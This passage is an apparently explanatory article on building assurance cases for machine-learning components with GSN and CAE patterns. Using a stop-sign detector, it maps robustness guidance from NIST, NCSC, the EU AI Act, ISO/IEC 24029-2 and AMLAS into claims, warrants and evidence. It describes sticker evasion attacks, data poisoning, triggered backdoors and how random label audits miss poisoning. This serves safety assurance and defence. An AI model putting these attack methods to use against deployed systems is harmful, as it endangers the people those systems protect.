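# Argument patterns that turn machine-learning robustness guidance into assurance cases

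## Assurance arguments and attacks on learned components

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. If the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require one. Besides presenting evidence such as test reports, an assurance case must explain why that evidence should convince anyone, with the reasoning laid out so that an assessor can identify the exact step they don't accept.

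Machine learning (ML) makes the reasoning harder to supply. Engineers write conventional software to a detailed specification and can then argue that the code meets it. For an ML component, they collect labelled examples, and a training algorithm searches for a function that fits those examples and, ideally, new inputs too. The data takes the place of much of the specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which has six stages, each with an argument template for developers to fill in.

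Paterson and colleagues' worked example is a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. For each frame of camera video, the detector outputs boxes around the objects it has located and a label for each box, such as "stop sign". A database tracks the objects from frame to frame, and a decision component uses it to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed and cause a collision. One missed frame matters little because the same sign appears in many frames, but a run of misses can leave the car too little room to brake. A false detection is also hazardous, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues set numerical limits on both errors.

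### A small argument in GSN

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments as diagrams. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company. The notation has six core elements. A simplified argument for the detector, condensed from the AMLAS structures, uses all of them:

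- Goal G1: "The object detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment."
  - Context C1: the document that describes the roads, weather and traffic, and so fixes what "defined environment" covers.
  - Assumption A1: "The vehicle-level safety process has identified the right requirements for the detector."
  - Strategy S1: "Argument over performance and robustness requirements."
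    - Justification J1: a few lines on why these two kinds of requirement are enough.
    - Goal G2: "The detector meets its performance requirements." Solution Sn1: test results on ordinary road images.
    - Goal G3: "The detector keeps meeting them in rain, fog and glare." Solution Sn2: test results on images with those conditions.

A goal holds a claim, so its text must be a sentence that could be true or false. A strategy describes how a goal breaks down into sub-goals and should make no claims of its own. A solution also makes no claim and only refers to an item of evidence.

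Two kinds of line join the elements. "Supported by" lines run from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its test results. "In context of" lines connect contexts, assumptions and justifications to the elements they qualify. By drawing the supporting lines under G1, the author asserts that G2 and G3, if both true, are sufficient for G1. The reader has to judge whether they are, and SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

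An assumption applies to everything in the argument below the point where the author attached it, so A1 applies to the test results at the bottom without being repeated there. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, so J1 explains only the step at S1.

Every supporting line needs a warrant, a reason why the lower item supports the upper one. For the split at S1, the author can put the warrant in J1. The last step down to the evidence has fewer places for one, because core GSN doesn't allow a strategy between a goal and a solution. To explain why a set of foggy test images supports a claim about fog on a real road, an author can attach a justification to G3 or use an assurance claim point, which is an optional extension of the notation. This is a small solid square on a line or an element, showing that there is a separate argument for having confidence in it.

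SCSC illustrates claim points with an insulin pump whose safety argument cites the pump's design documents. One claim point is attached to the documents and leads to an argument that they are trustworthy, for example that the author used the correct version. Another is attached to the line connecting the documents to the safety claim and leads to an argument that they still describe the pump in use. This second argument is needed even if the documents are perfect, because a patient might have modified the pump.

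### The same argument in CAE

The main alternative notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard on assurance cases, mentions both notations. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, used CAE in a set of argument structures for autonomous systems, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

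In CAE, the detector's top claim would be the text of G1. A decomposition argument node would split it into sub-claims on performance and robustness, and evidence incorporation argument nodes would connect those sub-claims to the test results. The other types of argument node are substitution (moving from one object to an equivalent one), concretion (giving a vague term a precise definition) and calculation or proof.

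The most important difference between CAE and GSN is how they handle the warrant. The CAE author puts a side claim beside each argument node, here something like "meeting both kinds of requirement is sufficient for the safety requirements". The side claim can have its own evidence, and it counts as an assumption if the author simply asserts it. This is stricter than a GSN note, at least on paper. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they often leave side claims out of an outline for brevity, but add that a real case would need them.

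### What a pattern adds

Much of the detector's argument would also work for a pedestrian detector or a system that reads medical scans. An argument pattern keeps the reusable structure and replaces the particulars with placeholders, which appear in curly brackets in GSN. The top goal of AMLAS begins "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". To instantiate the pattern, a developer replaces "{ML component}" with "The object detection component" and the context "{Description of system and system architecture}" with the title of an actual report.

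GSN patterns also have symbols for structure that varies from case to case. A solid ball on a line means the part below it repeats, so a detector with five robustness requirements gets five branches. A hollow ball marks an optional branch. A solid diamond marks a choice between alternatives, with a label such as "1 of 3" showing how many the developer must use.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of a user's thinking a pattern can replace. Bloomfield and colleagues, who call their patterns templates, describe a range from a legal form for a will, where the user only fills in names, to a blank word-processor template, which takes care of routine matters but leaves the hard work to the writer. They regard their own templates as scaffolding and accompany the diagrams with long discussions of how to adapt them. Paterson and colleagues also warn that people may reuse an argument where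 it doesn't fit. As a remedy, they propose explicit patterns, which capture the essence of an argument without the details of the case it came from.

### Five conditions of a premise

A premise here is anything that must hold for the top claim to follow, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In an assurance case built from a pattern, an unsupported premise can be in any of five conditions.

| Condition | What the diagram shows | Example for the detector |
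|---|---|---|
| Uninstantiated | A placeholder in curly brackets | "{ML robustness safety requirements}", still empty |
| Marked undeveloped | A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | "The test images represent the roads the car will use", with nothing beneath it |
| Assumed | An oval marked A | "The vehicle-level safety process has identified the right requirements" |
| Justified only by a free-text note | An oval marked J | A paragraph on why performance and robustness are enough |
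| Absent from the pattern | Nothing | Nobody has altered the training images |

An uninstantiated premise isn't yet a statement about any particular system. SCSC wants none left in a delivered argument unless the author supplies the missing values alongside it, usually in a table. An undeveloped premise is a complete claim that its author has marked with a diamond to show that it still needs support. SCSC allows a goal to be marked as both uninstantiated and undeveloped when it needs both values and support.

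An assumption needs no supporting evidence, since SCSC defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and everything beneath it in the argument is conditional on it. Making an assumption is often reasonable. AMLAS, for example, assumes that the wider safety process has identified the requirements on the ML component, which is a job for the engineers who analyse the whole vehicle. But a safety case can just as easily use an assumption to avoid a difficult question, and the diagram marks both kinds with the same oval.

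A free-text justification in GSN is structurally close to an assumption. SCSC's mapping of GSN onto a common data model for assurance cases turns an assumption into a claim with the status "assumed" and a justification into a claim with the status "axiomatic". GSN does not let an author attach supporting evidence to either. The AMLAS pattern for data, for example, sorts data requirements into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and leaves a placeholder for the rationale that these types are sufficient. A developer can fill in that placeholder with three sentences of good or bad reasoning. For a rationale that needs more support, SCSC lets the author replace the justification with a reference to a goal elsewhere in the case, where the rationale gets an argument and evidence like any other claim.

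An absent premise is one that the argument depends on but that no element represents. In the small argument above, G1 depends on the training images being what the developers believe them to be, but no goal, assumption or note includes this premise. If someone had tampered with the images, the detector could pass both sets of tests and still be unsafe.

An absent premise is also the hardest condition for a reviewer to notice. The others are visible in the written argument, so a reader or a program can find and list them. SCSC recommends that reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check that it is well formed and clear enough to follow, and only then attack the reasoning. The check for form catches circular arguments and unsupported claims, and software may be able to do part of it. An argument with an absent premise passes this check because every goal that appears in it has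 something underneath. The omission then has to be caught when attacking the reasoning, and SCSC's guidance warns that a reviewer needs extensive domain knowledge to realise that something is missing. SCSC cites no experiment for this, but it is hard to doubt. A reviewer familiar with GSN can spot a hollow diamond, but noticing that nobody has ruled out tampering requires knowing that people tamper with training data, which a specialist in braking distances may never have needed to know.

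Patterns can make the problem worse. A team that fills every placeholder and develops every diamond can reasonably feel finished, but it has only dealt with the premises that the pattern's author thought of. SCSC tries to limit this by asking for a written description with each pattern, including its underlying principles and assumptions and the work that remains after applying it. A premise missing from the diagram may therefore appear in the text. For example, Paterson and colleagues write that a developer may need confidence arguments for the documents that serve as context in their first pattern. They say they left these arguments out of the diagram to keep it clear, so a team that copies only the diagram will miss this advice.

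### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of an argument. One of the two main kinds is the rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, an incident report that describes a failure rebuts a safety case's claim that the failure has never occurred.

An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from evidence to claim without disputing the evidence. In SCSC's example, a driver is doing 80 mph, so one might conclude that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the car is on a private road, the speed is still correct but no longer supports that conclusion, and the driver may be doing nothing illegal. Elsewhere in the same standard, SCSC uses "rebuttal" for a challenge by a supported counter-argument and "undercutting" for one by additional facts, an inconsistency it acknowledges in a footnote.

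Absent premises and undercutting defeaters are closely related. Someone who notices that the detector's argument depends on untampered images, and has grounds to doubt that the images are untampered, has an undercutting defeater against the step from the test results to G3, even if the test results are accurate. SCSC warns reviewers that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it. It also warns against raising too many such challenges. Assurance arguments are inductive, so in theory someone can always invent another circumstance that would break the inference, and a reviewer has to judge which ones deserve an answer.

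### Attacks on a learned component

Attacks on a learned component are one family of such circumstances, and they have a large research literature. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by when they happen.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output. The change is often so slight that a person would still recognise the object. The attacker needn't hack into the car. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers evaded a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Object detectors are harder to attack because the attacker has to defeat several bounding boxes at different scales, but researchers have designed physical attacks against them too.

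In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, most often by adding or modifying some of the training examples. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the first published backdoor attack of this kind, from 2017, the researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned the attackers' label to any image with the patch. A similar attack on the detector could make it find every ordinary stop sign but miss any with a yellow square in one corner. The test results would look fine unless the test images included yellow squares. Poisoning is the usual way to create a backdoor, but an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one.

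Whether any of this threatens a given system depends on who might attack it and how. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, and what they can reach and change. One threat model for the detector might describe a person who wants cars to run a particular junction, has studied a copy of the model, and can put stickers on the sign but can't touch the car or its training data. Another might describe a contractor who labels training images. The main concern is evasion with the first attacker and poisoning with the second, and evidence that the detector resists one mostly doesn't show whether it resists the other.

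An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Suppose developers add a filter that removes sticker-like patches from each frame, and show that the old stickers no longer work. That result covers only an attacker who keeps using the old stickers. An adaptive attacker would study the filter and look for a pattern that survives it. Vassilev and colleagues want developers to test defences against adaptive attackers.

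### Two meanings of robustness

Safety engineers and security researchers use "robustness" to mean different things. Paterson and colleagues call a model robust if it performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For the stop-sign detector, they list differences in rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and how obscured or damaged the sign is. Vassilev and colleagues use the word to mean the ability to withstand attacks.

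A little notation shows how far apart these are. Simplify the detector to a function $h$ that gives one answer per frame, and let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for frame $x$. Robustness to natural variation is then a requirement on proportions. For each condition $c$, such as heavy rain, the detector must be right often enough on the frames a car would meet in that condition:

$$P_{x \sim D_c}\,[\,h(x) = f(x)\,] \ge t$$

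Here $D_c$ is the distribution of those frames and $t$ is the threshold. Robustness to chosen inputs is a requirement on the worst case. If $A$ is the set of alterations $\delta$ that the attacker is able to make, the detector must be right for every one of them:

$$h(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } \delta \in A$$

Testing a sample is a sensible way to check the first requirement but a poor way to check the second. Suppose exactly one of a million possible placements of a small sticker on a stop sign makes the detector miss the sign. A tester who tries 10,000 placements at random has about a 1% chance of finding it, and will most likely report no failures. That result is good evidence about stickers that land on signs by accident, but an attacker can use knowledge of the model to search for the failing placement, and needs to find it only once.

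A single table entry can cover both senses. For example, Paterson and colleagues list a sign that is 10% obscured among their conditions. Mud, a branch or an attacker's sticker might cover that much, but the attacker would choose which part of the sign to cover.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof about a model's behaviour, narrows the gap in some cases. Paterson and colleagues discuss a tool that can prove, for each image in a verification set, that no amount of fog below a certain level will change the model's answer. The proof covers every level in that range, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the level. But it covers only those images and fog as the tool models it, so it gives no assurance about stickers.

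## Turning a clause of a standard into a claim with evidence

Guidance on robustness, whether to bad weather or to attackers, mostly consists of actions for developers, such as testing the model on unusual inputs, vetting the people who label the images, and keeping records. An assurance case, however, needs claims about the system. Converting a clause into a claim is easy to get wrong because the same clause can yield two quite different claims.

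The invented clause "The developer shall test the detector in adverse weather" could become a conformance claim, "The developer tested the detector in adverse weather", or a property claim, "The detector finds stop signs reliably in adverse weather". A dated test report is enough to establish the conformance claim, but that claim would be true even if the detector had failed every test. Few real clauses are this loosely worded, but milder cases are common. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires readable source code and a review of every module. A team that reviews every module for bugs, but never checks whether someone new to the code could follow it, arguably meets the wording of the review requirement but misses part of its purpose.

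Write $C$ for "the developer did what the clause asks" and $P$ for the property that the clause is there to secure. Getting from $C$ to $P$ takes a further statement, the warrant:

$$W:\ \text{for a component like this, used like this, } C \text{ is a good reason to believe } P$$

$W$ is an ordinary claim about the world, and it can be false when $C$ is true. Weather testing is a good reason to trust the detector if the tests covered the weather the car will meet, the detector passed, and the car runs the version the developer tested. If any of these conditions fails, $C$ is still true but does not support $P$.

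Standards rarely state $W$. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, notes that guidelines and standards essentially specify only the evidence to produce, whereas an assurance case adds the argument. Jackson (2013), in *5 Criteria for Credibility*, slides for a meeting on software certification, calls claims like "S was built using IEC61508" arguments by delegation because the developer leaves the reasoning to someone else. Jackson gives these arguments "minimal credibility" and considers them adequate for a system's consumers but not for its producers.

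Aviation software has a good safety record, and its certification relies heavily on a standard, but it is hard to say how much of that record is due to the standard. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean.

### Recovering the argument behind a standard

In *Structured Assurance Cases*, Ankrum and Kromholz (2005) of the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, made an early attempt to reconstruct the reasons behind standards' clauses. They modelled three standards as assurance cases: DO-178B for airborne software, ISO 14971 for medical devices, and the Common Criteria for the security of IT products. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, report that the work explored two hypotheses, that all assurance cases have similar components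 and that a standard implies their structure. The top claim of the DO-178B case was that the standard's considerations "are taken into account", and each chapter of the standard supplied a sub-claim. The whole case argues for conformance, so a reader could accept all of it without learning why the software should be safe.

Holloway and Graydon, at NASA, looked for the reasoning underlying DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. The standard grades software from Level A (most critical) to Level E (no objectives) by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. They found that the top claim for Level D is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety, and that this claim rests on two premises. One is that the software's high-level requirements properly refine the requirements passed down from the aircraft system, and the other is that the executable code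 properly refines those high-level requirements.

Both premises are about correctness, yet the conclusion is about safety. The argument connects them by assuming that a separate safety process, outside DO-178C, ensures that the requirements cover everything needed for safety. Developers must also report any requirements they add, so that the safety engineers can check them. According to Holloway and Graydon, this dependence is so hard to see in the standard's text that some of the standard's critics seem unaware of it. The reconstruction therefore recovered a real warrant and the condition on which it holds. The warrant doesn't transfer neatly to the stop-sign detector, because nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in every possible frame and then check the model against that description.

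The lower steps of the argument lack stated reasons. DO-178C calls for Level D developers to show that their high-level requirements comply with and trace back to the system requirements, and that they are accurate and consistent. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why these checks suffice, either in the standard or in a companion document with 84 frequently asked questions and 21 discussion papers. They had a rule against speculating, so they wrote a warrant that merely asserts that the checks suffice.

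They doubt guessing would have worked any better. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level of criticality and not another. So for many of the warrants, there may never have been a shared position to recover.

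Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, reconstructed a standard's argument in order to criticise it. The analyst starts with the claim that people want conformance to support, whether or not the standard states it. The analyst then links the required evidence to that claim in the standard's own words, leaving a gap wherever the standard's reasoning skips a step. Next, the analyst criticises the reconstructed argument as a reviewer would criticise a safety case, and finally rereads the standard to discard any problem that the reconstruction introduced.

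Applying the method to the Common Criteria produced 173 issues, 52 of which turned out not to reflect a fault in the standard. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned poor explanations, and most of the rest concerned vagueness. One person without particular expertise in software security did the analysis over several weeks, and Graydon and Kelly had no objective measure of how serious an issue was. The count is good evidence that a much-reviewed standard still had gaps that a structured reading could find, but weaker evidence of how much those gaps matter.

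Two of the gaps have close parallels in machine learning. At the higher of the Common Criteria's seven assurance levels, the source code must be detailed enough to generate the product without further design decisions. This doesn't show that the developer generated the product from that code. The same problem arises when a developer tests one set of model weights and ships another. The other gap concerns security at the developer's site, which for an ML component might include the office where people label images. From level 3 upwards, evaluators confirm that the documentation describes the protective measures and that the developer applies them. Only levels 6 and 7 also require the documentation to justify that the measures are enough.

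Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, built a reusable template from the main functional safety standard for cars. Their "Flip-It" rule reverses a sequence of process steps, so that the last step becomes the top claim and each earlier step supports the one after it. For example, ISO 26262 has the developer define the product, plan the safety work, analyse hazards and then write a functional safety concept, so the template puts the claim about the safety concept at the top. The rule applied to 218 of the 349 core requirements. Where one step depends on several others, a conjunctive rule makes each of them a sub-claim.

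These rules make the work systematic, and Chowdhury and colleagues had not yet met a requirement that they couldn't place. But the order in which engineers do things is not in itself a reason to believe the result. In their example, "Safety plan exists, and is refined if necessary" is a conformance claim wherever it appears in the diagram. Their completeness rule is more ambitious and supplies part of the warrant. For a claim such as "all hazards are mitigated", they add a claim that the search for hazards was thorough, with support for the process, its results and the expertise of the people who did it.

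### A translation procedure

These methods overlap enough to combine into one procedure.

1. **Classify the clause.** An outcome clause describes the system and can become a goal almost directly. An activity clause describes something people do, a document clause asks for a record, and a definition fixes what a word means. Holloway and Graydon turned objectives that only require an item to exist into context, and put most process objectives into a separate argument about confidence in the evidence. Many real clauses are mixtures that need splitting.
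2. **Rewrite it as a proposition with a scope.** The subject should be the component or its data, where possible, and not the developer. The scope says which version, in which environment, and against which attacker if there is one.
3. **Attach context.** Words like "appropriate", "sufficient" and "trusted" have no fixed meaning until someone supplies a threshold or refers to a document that does.
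4. **State the warrant.** If the standard gives a reason, use it. If it doesn't, the developer has to supply one and should say so, because an assessor may otherwise credit it to the committee.
5. **Name the evidence.** Chowdhury and colleagues specify both the kind of evidence and the criteria for accepting it. A heading like "test report" is too little, since a report of failed tests also fits under it.
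6. **Mark what is missing.** Empty placeholders and undeveloped goals keep their GSN marks. The developer adds any absent premise as a goal or an assumption so that a reviewer can see it.

Step 2 does most to separate property from conformance, but step 4 is harder.

### A principle about where data comes from

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published version 1 of its *Principles for the security of machine learning* in August 2022. The document is explicitly neither a checklist nor a comprehensive assurance framework, so the claim "we comply with the NCSC principles" has no settled meaning. One principle is that developers should obtain data and models from a trusted source. Its goals include understanding the data supply chain and having validation and verification processes "sufficient" to ensure that the data can be trusted.

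Most of this describes activity and the developer's state of mind. A team could truthfully claim to understand its suppliers and still have bought bad data. Only the last few words describe an outcome, which for the detector might become the claim "Nobody has altered the images or labels in training set {version} so as to change how the detector treats stop signs." The context would include the list of suppliers and a threat model specifying whether the people who label the images count as possible attackers. NCSC plainly thinks they can, since it advises vetting labellers in proportion to the harm that mislabelling could do.

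For evidence, NCSC suggests having several people label each input and flagging disagreements, limiting how much of the dataset any one labeller can access, and auditing random samples of labels from outside suppliers. Each measure needs its own warrant. Comparing labels can expose a single dishonest labeller but may fail if the labellers collude.

The random audit is more interesting because its stated purpose is to assess error rates. Suppose 50 of 100,000 images carry a malicious label and the developer checks 1,000 at random. The chance of drawing at least one of the 50 is about

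$$1-\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000}\right)^{50}\approx 0.40$$

The same audit would estimate an ordinary labelling error rate of 2% to within a percentage point, so it is good evidence about careless labelling, but it is more likely than not to miss the attack. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one malicious label, the developer would have to check about 5,800 images. Even a check of that size helps only if the tampering is visible in the labels, and Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks in which it isn't.

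The goal about untampered data should keep its hollow diamond, which marks it as undeveloped, until the developer has stronger evidence. NCSC mentions techniques for finding poisoned examples but suggests them only as a last resort, because most of the testing has been academic. A developer who cited these techniques as recommended practice would overstate NCSC's guidance.

### The duty to resist attacks in the EU AI Act

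Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, first sets an outcome. A high-risk AI system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The paragraph then requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion attacks, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

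The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The Act leaves cars to vehicle type-approval law and only requires the Commission to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account when it makes rules under that law. The stop-sign detector can still show what the wording would require.

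A partial translation might look like this:

- Goal: "Release {number} of the detector stays within its limits on missed and false detections under every attack in the threat model."
  - Context: the threat model, which covers stickers on signs and tampering with purchased images.
  - Justification: why the developer left out attacks on confidentiality.
  - Strategy: argue over each way of attacking the detector.
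    - Goal: "The detector stays within its limits when an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign." Solution: results from testers who tried to defeat it.
    - Goal: "Nobody has tampered with the purchased images." Undeveloped.
    - Goal: "The threat model includes every attack that an unauthorised third party could plausibly mount." Undeveloped.

The last goal isn't in the Act, but the argument is incomplete without it, because a developer could call the system "resilient" just by writing a short threat model. The meaning of "unauthorised" also has to be clear. For example, a contractor who labels images has permission to handle the data but not to falsify it, so the developer should record whether the claim covers that person.

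The Act lists kinds of measures without explaining why they would make a system resilient, and "where appropriate" leaves the choice to the developer. Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of this. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that the delay is partly meant to allow standards to be ready before the duties apply, and that standards should help companies turn legal requirements into concrete processes. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

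This presumption legally substitutes $C$ for $P$. It may be a sensible way to run a market with thousands of products, but it only determines who has to prove what. It doesn't answer the engineering question of whether the detector resists stickers.

### A standard for mathematical proof

ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, is a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It is mostly about activity, so a plain conformance claim would be that the developer followed the methodology. The useful claim comes from what the developer proved. A typical result for an image classifier, again treating the detector as a function $h$ with one answer per frame, is

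$$h(x+\delta)=h(x)\quad\text{for all } x\in V \text{ and all } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $V$ is a finite set of images, and the condition on $\delta$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

This proposition is unusually precise, but a safety case needs a stronger claim. The formula requires only that the answer doesn't change, so a detector that misses a sign before and after the image is altered satisfies it. The developer has to add that $h(x)$ is correct for each image in $V$, which is easy to check. It is harder to argue that $V$ represents the road, or that the permitted changes include the ones an attacker would make. A sticker changes a small number of pixels by a large amount, so it isn't a permitted change when $\varepsilon$ is small.

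The argument also needs a warrant about the proof itself. The developer must show that the proof tool is sound and that it analysed the network that runs in the car. Graydon and Kelly criticised the Common Criteria for demanding formal proofs at its highest level without evidence that the proof tools were fit for use. A formal proof may not be available for a large detector at all, since Vassilev and colleagues describe formal verification as costly, hard to scale and restricted in the operations it supports.

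### A report on the limits of defences

The March 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance and states that it sets no legal requirement. Its passages on defences contain findings, for example that many proposed defences against evasion attacks proved ineffective against stronger attacks. A finding fits none of the four classes in step 1, because it isn't an outcome that the detector should achieve and nobody can comply with it.

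In the Article 15(5) argument, the goal about stickers rests on test results, with the warrant that a detector which survived these tests will survive other stickers. The finding belongs in the case as a defeater because it undercuts that warrant. The developer can answer with results from adaptive attackers, or narrow the goal to the attacks in the tests and look for protection elsewhere in the car.

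Vassilev and colleagues point towards that second answer when they say that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing where they trust models in high-stakes settings. Similarly, NCSC says that complete security against adversaries will never be possible, and recommends considering how the wider system could limit the damage from a compromised ML component. For example, the car might use a map to slow down at known junctions whether or not the detector finds a sign, and the argument would then need a claim about the map.

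A developer who claims that a product "conforms to" this taxonomy has misread it. Citing it properly will usually make a safety case harder to finish.

### Standards that ask for the argument

Some newer guidance for autonomous systems reduces the work of turning clauses into claims. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument that the AI system is safe enough in its context. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for material that is not yet a full international standard. A developer can't conform by submitting test reports alone, because the argument must also explain how they support the safety claim.

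Asking for an argument doesn't guarantee a good one, though. The Common Criteria already require a written rationale for the choice of assurance requirements, but Graydon and Kelly point out that their companion methodology accepts any explanation that has no obvious inconsistencies. An assessor who checks only that an argument exists is treating the clause as a requirement to produce a document.

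*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B; SCSC, 2022) sets objectives at three levels: the individual computation, the architecture around it, and the whole platform, such as a car. These objectives can already be outcomes, which removes many of the difficulties in step 2. One is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", which a developer can turn into a goal by adding a scope and saying what counts as tolerating an input.

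SCSC acknowledges using words like "appropriate" and "suitable" so that the guidance applies widely, and expects users to describe and justify how they interpret them. In effect, it asks for context and part of a warrant. It also expects evidence that the objectives have been met, but doesn't prescribe a structure for the safety argument. It mentions structured arguments as something users may offer to justify treating an objective superficially.

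AMLAS provides the argument templates that are missing here. The January 2022 edition of SCSC-153B includes a top-level mapping between AMLAS's objectives and its own. A team that has instantiated the AMLAS patterns can use such a mapping to find where the same evidence might serve both documents, and to spot objectives that its argument doesn't address. The mapping can't show that evidence sufficient for one document is sufficient for the other, because two objectives on the same topic can differ in scope. The developer still has to go back to step 2 and compare the propositions.

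### Conformance or explicit argument

One advantage of plain conformance is that it makes products easier to compare. The Common Criteria bundle their assurance requirements into seven standard packages, so a buyer comparing two products at the same level knows that both faced the same requirements. Free-form safety arguments have no common scale. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) standard on assurance cases aims to make them more comparable, but it governs their structure and terminology, not the quality of their contents.

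Conformance is also easier to audit, because checking that a test report covers what a clause lists takes less skill than judging a new line of reasoning. It may save money for the same reason, though the saving is easy to exaggerate. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that a level 4 Common Criteria evaluation took nine to 24 months and cost $140,000 to $340,000. Argument patterns reduce the cost of assurance cases, because developers and assessors can reuse reasoning they have already examined.

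The DO-178C committee's trouble suggests another, less noticed advantage of leaving the reasons out of a standard. Its members could agree on a list of objectives while disagreeing about the reasons for them, and the aviation industry got a usable standard. If they had needed to agree on a warrant for each objective, there might have been no standard. Holloway and Graydon believe their own project would have failed at its first outside review if they had tried to supply the reasons.

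But leaving out the reasons postpones the disagreement until the assessment. An assessor deciding whether evidence is enough will use their own idea of what the clause is for. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this helps explain why applicants report differences between assessors. A written warrant at least lets a developer and an assessor find out that they disagree before the testing budget is spent.

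For machine learning, an explicit argument is preferable to a bare claim of having followed the guidance, mainly because such a claim depends on the guidance's track record, and machine-learning guidance has hardly any. The DO-178 series began in 1982, so its users have had decades to notice when following it wasn't enough. SCSC says the justification for its own objectives is much stronger in theory than in practice, and that the objectives are not yet proven through use. NCSC says that many defences are imperfect or untested outside research.

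This doesn't require developers to give up conformance. A certificate or completed checklist can be a solution in a property argument if the developer writes down why it supports the goal above it. The strength of that reason depends on the system. Holloway and Graydon found it hard to judge the lower parts of the DO-178C argument in the abstract because the answers depended on the details of an actual project. They thought this showed some wisdom in the US aviation regulator's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

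## AMLAS: its argument patterns and what they say about attackers

AMLAS supplies much of the reasoning for ML components that most standards leave out. Researchers at the University of York developed it with money from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, and released it in February 2021, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses "shall" for required steps and includes notes and examples only to clarify. The same six people present the method again in a 2025 article (Paterson and colleagues, 2025).

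Both versions mainly cover offline supervised learning, where people label the examples first and training ends before the system goes into use. Hawkins and colleagues think reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, may also benefit, particularly from the stages on requirements and data. Paterson and colleagues add that their focus is traditional models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

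AMLAS also covers only the ML component, meaning the trained model and the hardware and software that run it. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have to supply the list of hazards, the acceptable level of risk and the safety requirements that the component must meet. Hawkins and colleagues therefore warn against using AMLAS without other standards.

### Six linked patterns

In the 2025 version, the patterns for the six stages have these main parts:

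| Stage | Top goal | Main sub-goals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | G1.1: the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | Development (stage 2) and deployment (stage 6) | None of its own |
| 2. Requirements | G2.1: the model, as developed, satisfies the allocated requirements | G2.2: the model satisfies the ML safety requirements. G2.3: these are a valid development of the allocated requirements | Expert review or simulation, for G2.3 |
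| 3. Data | G3.1: the data for development and verification is sufficient | G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient. G3.3: the data meets them | A report justifying the data requirements; validation results |
| 4. Learning | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient | G4.2: the model meets its requirements on internal test data. G4.3: the development approach is sufficient | Internal test results; the model development log |
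| 5. Verification | G5.1: the model satisfies {ML safety requirement} | G5.2: verification is independent of development. G5.3: tests show that the model meets the requirement. G5.4: proofs show that it has the specified properties | Test results; proofs; a justification of the verification data |
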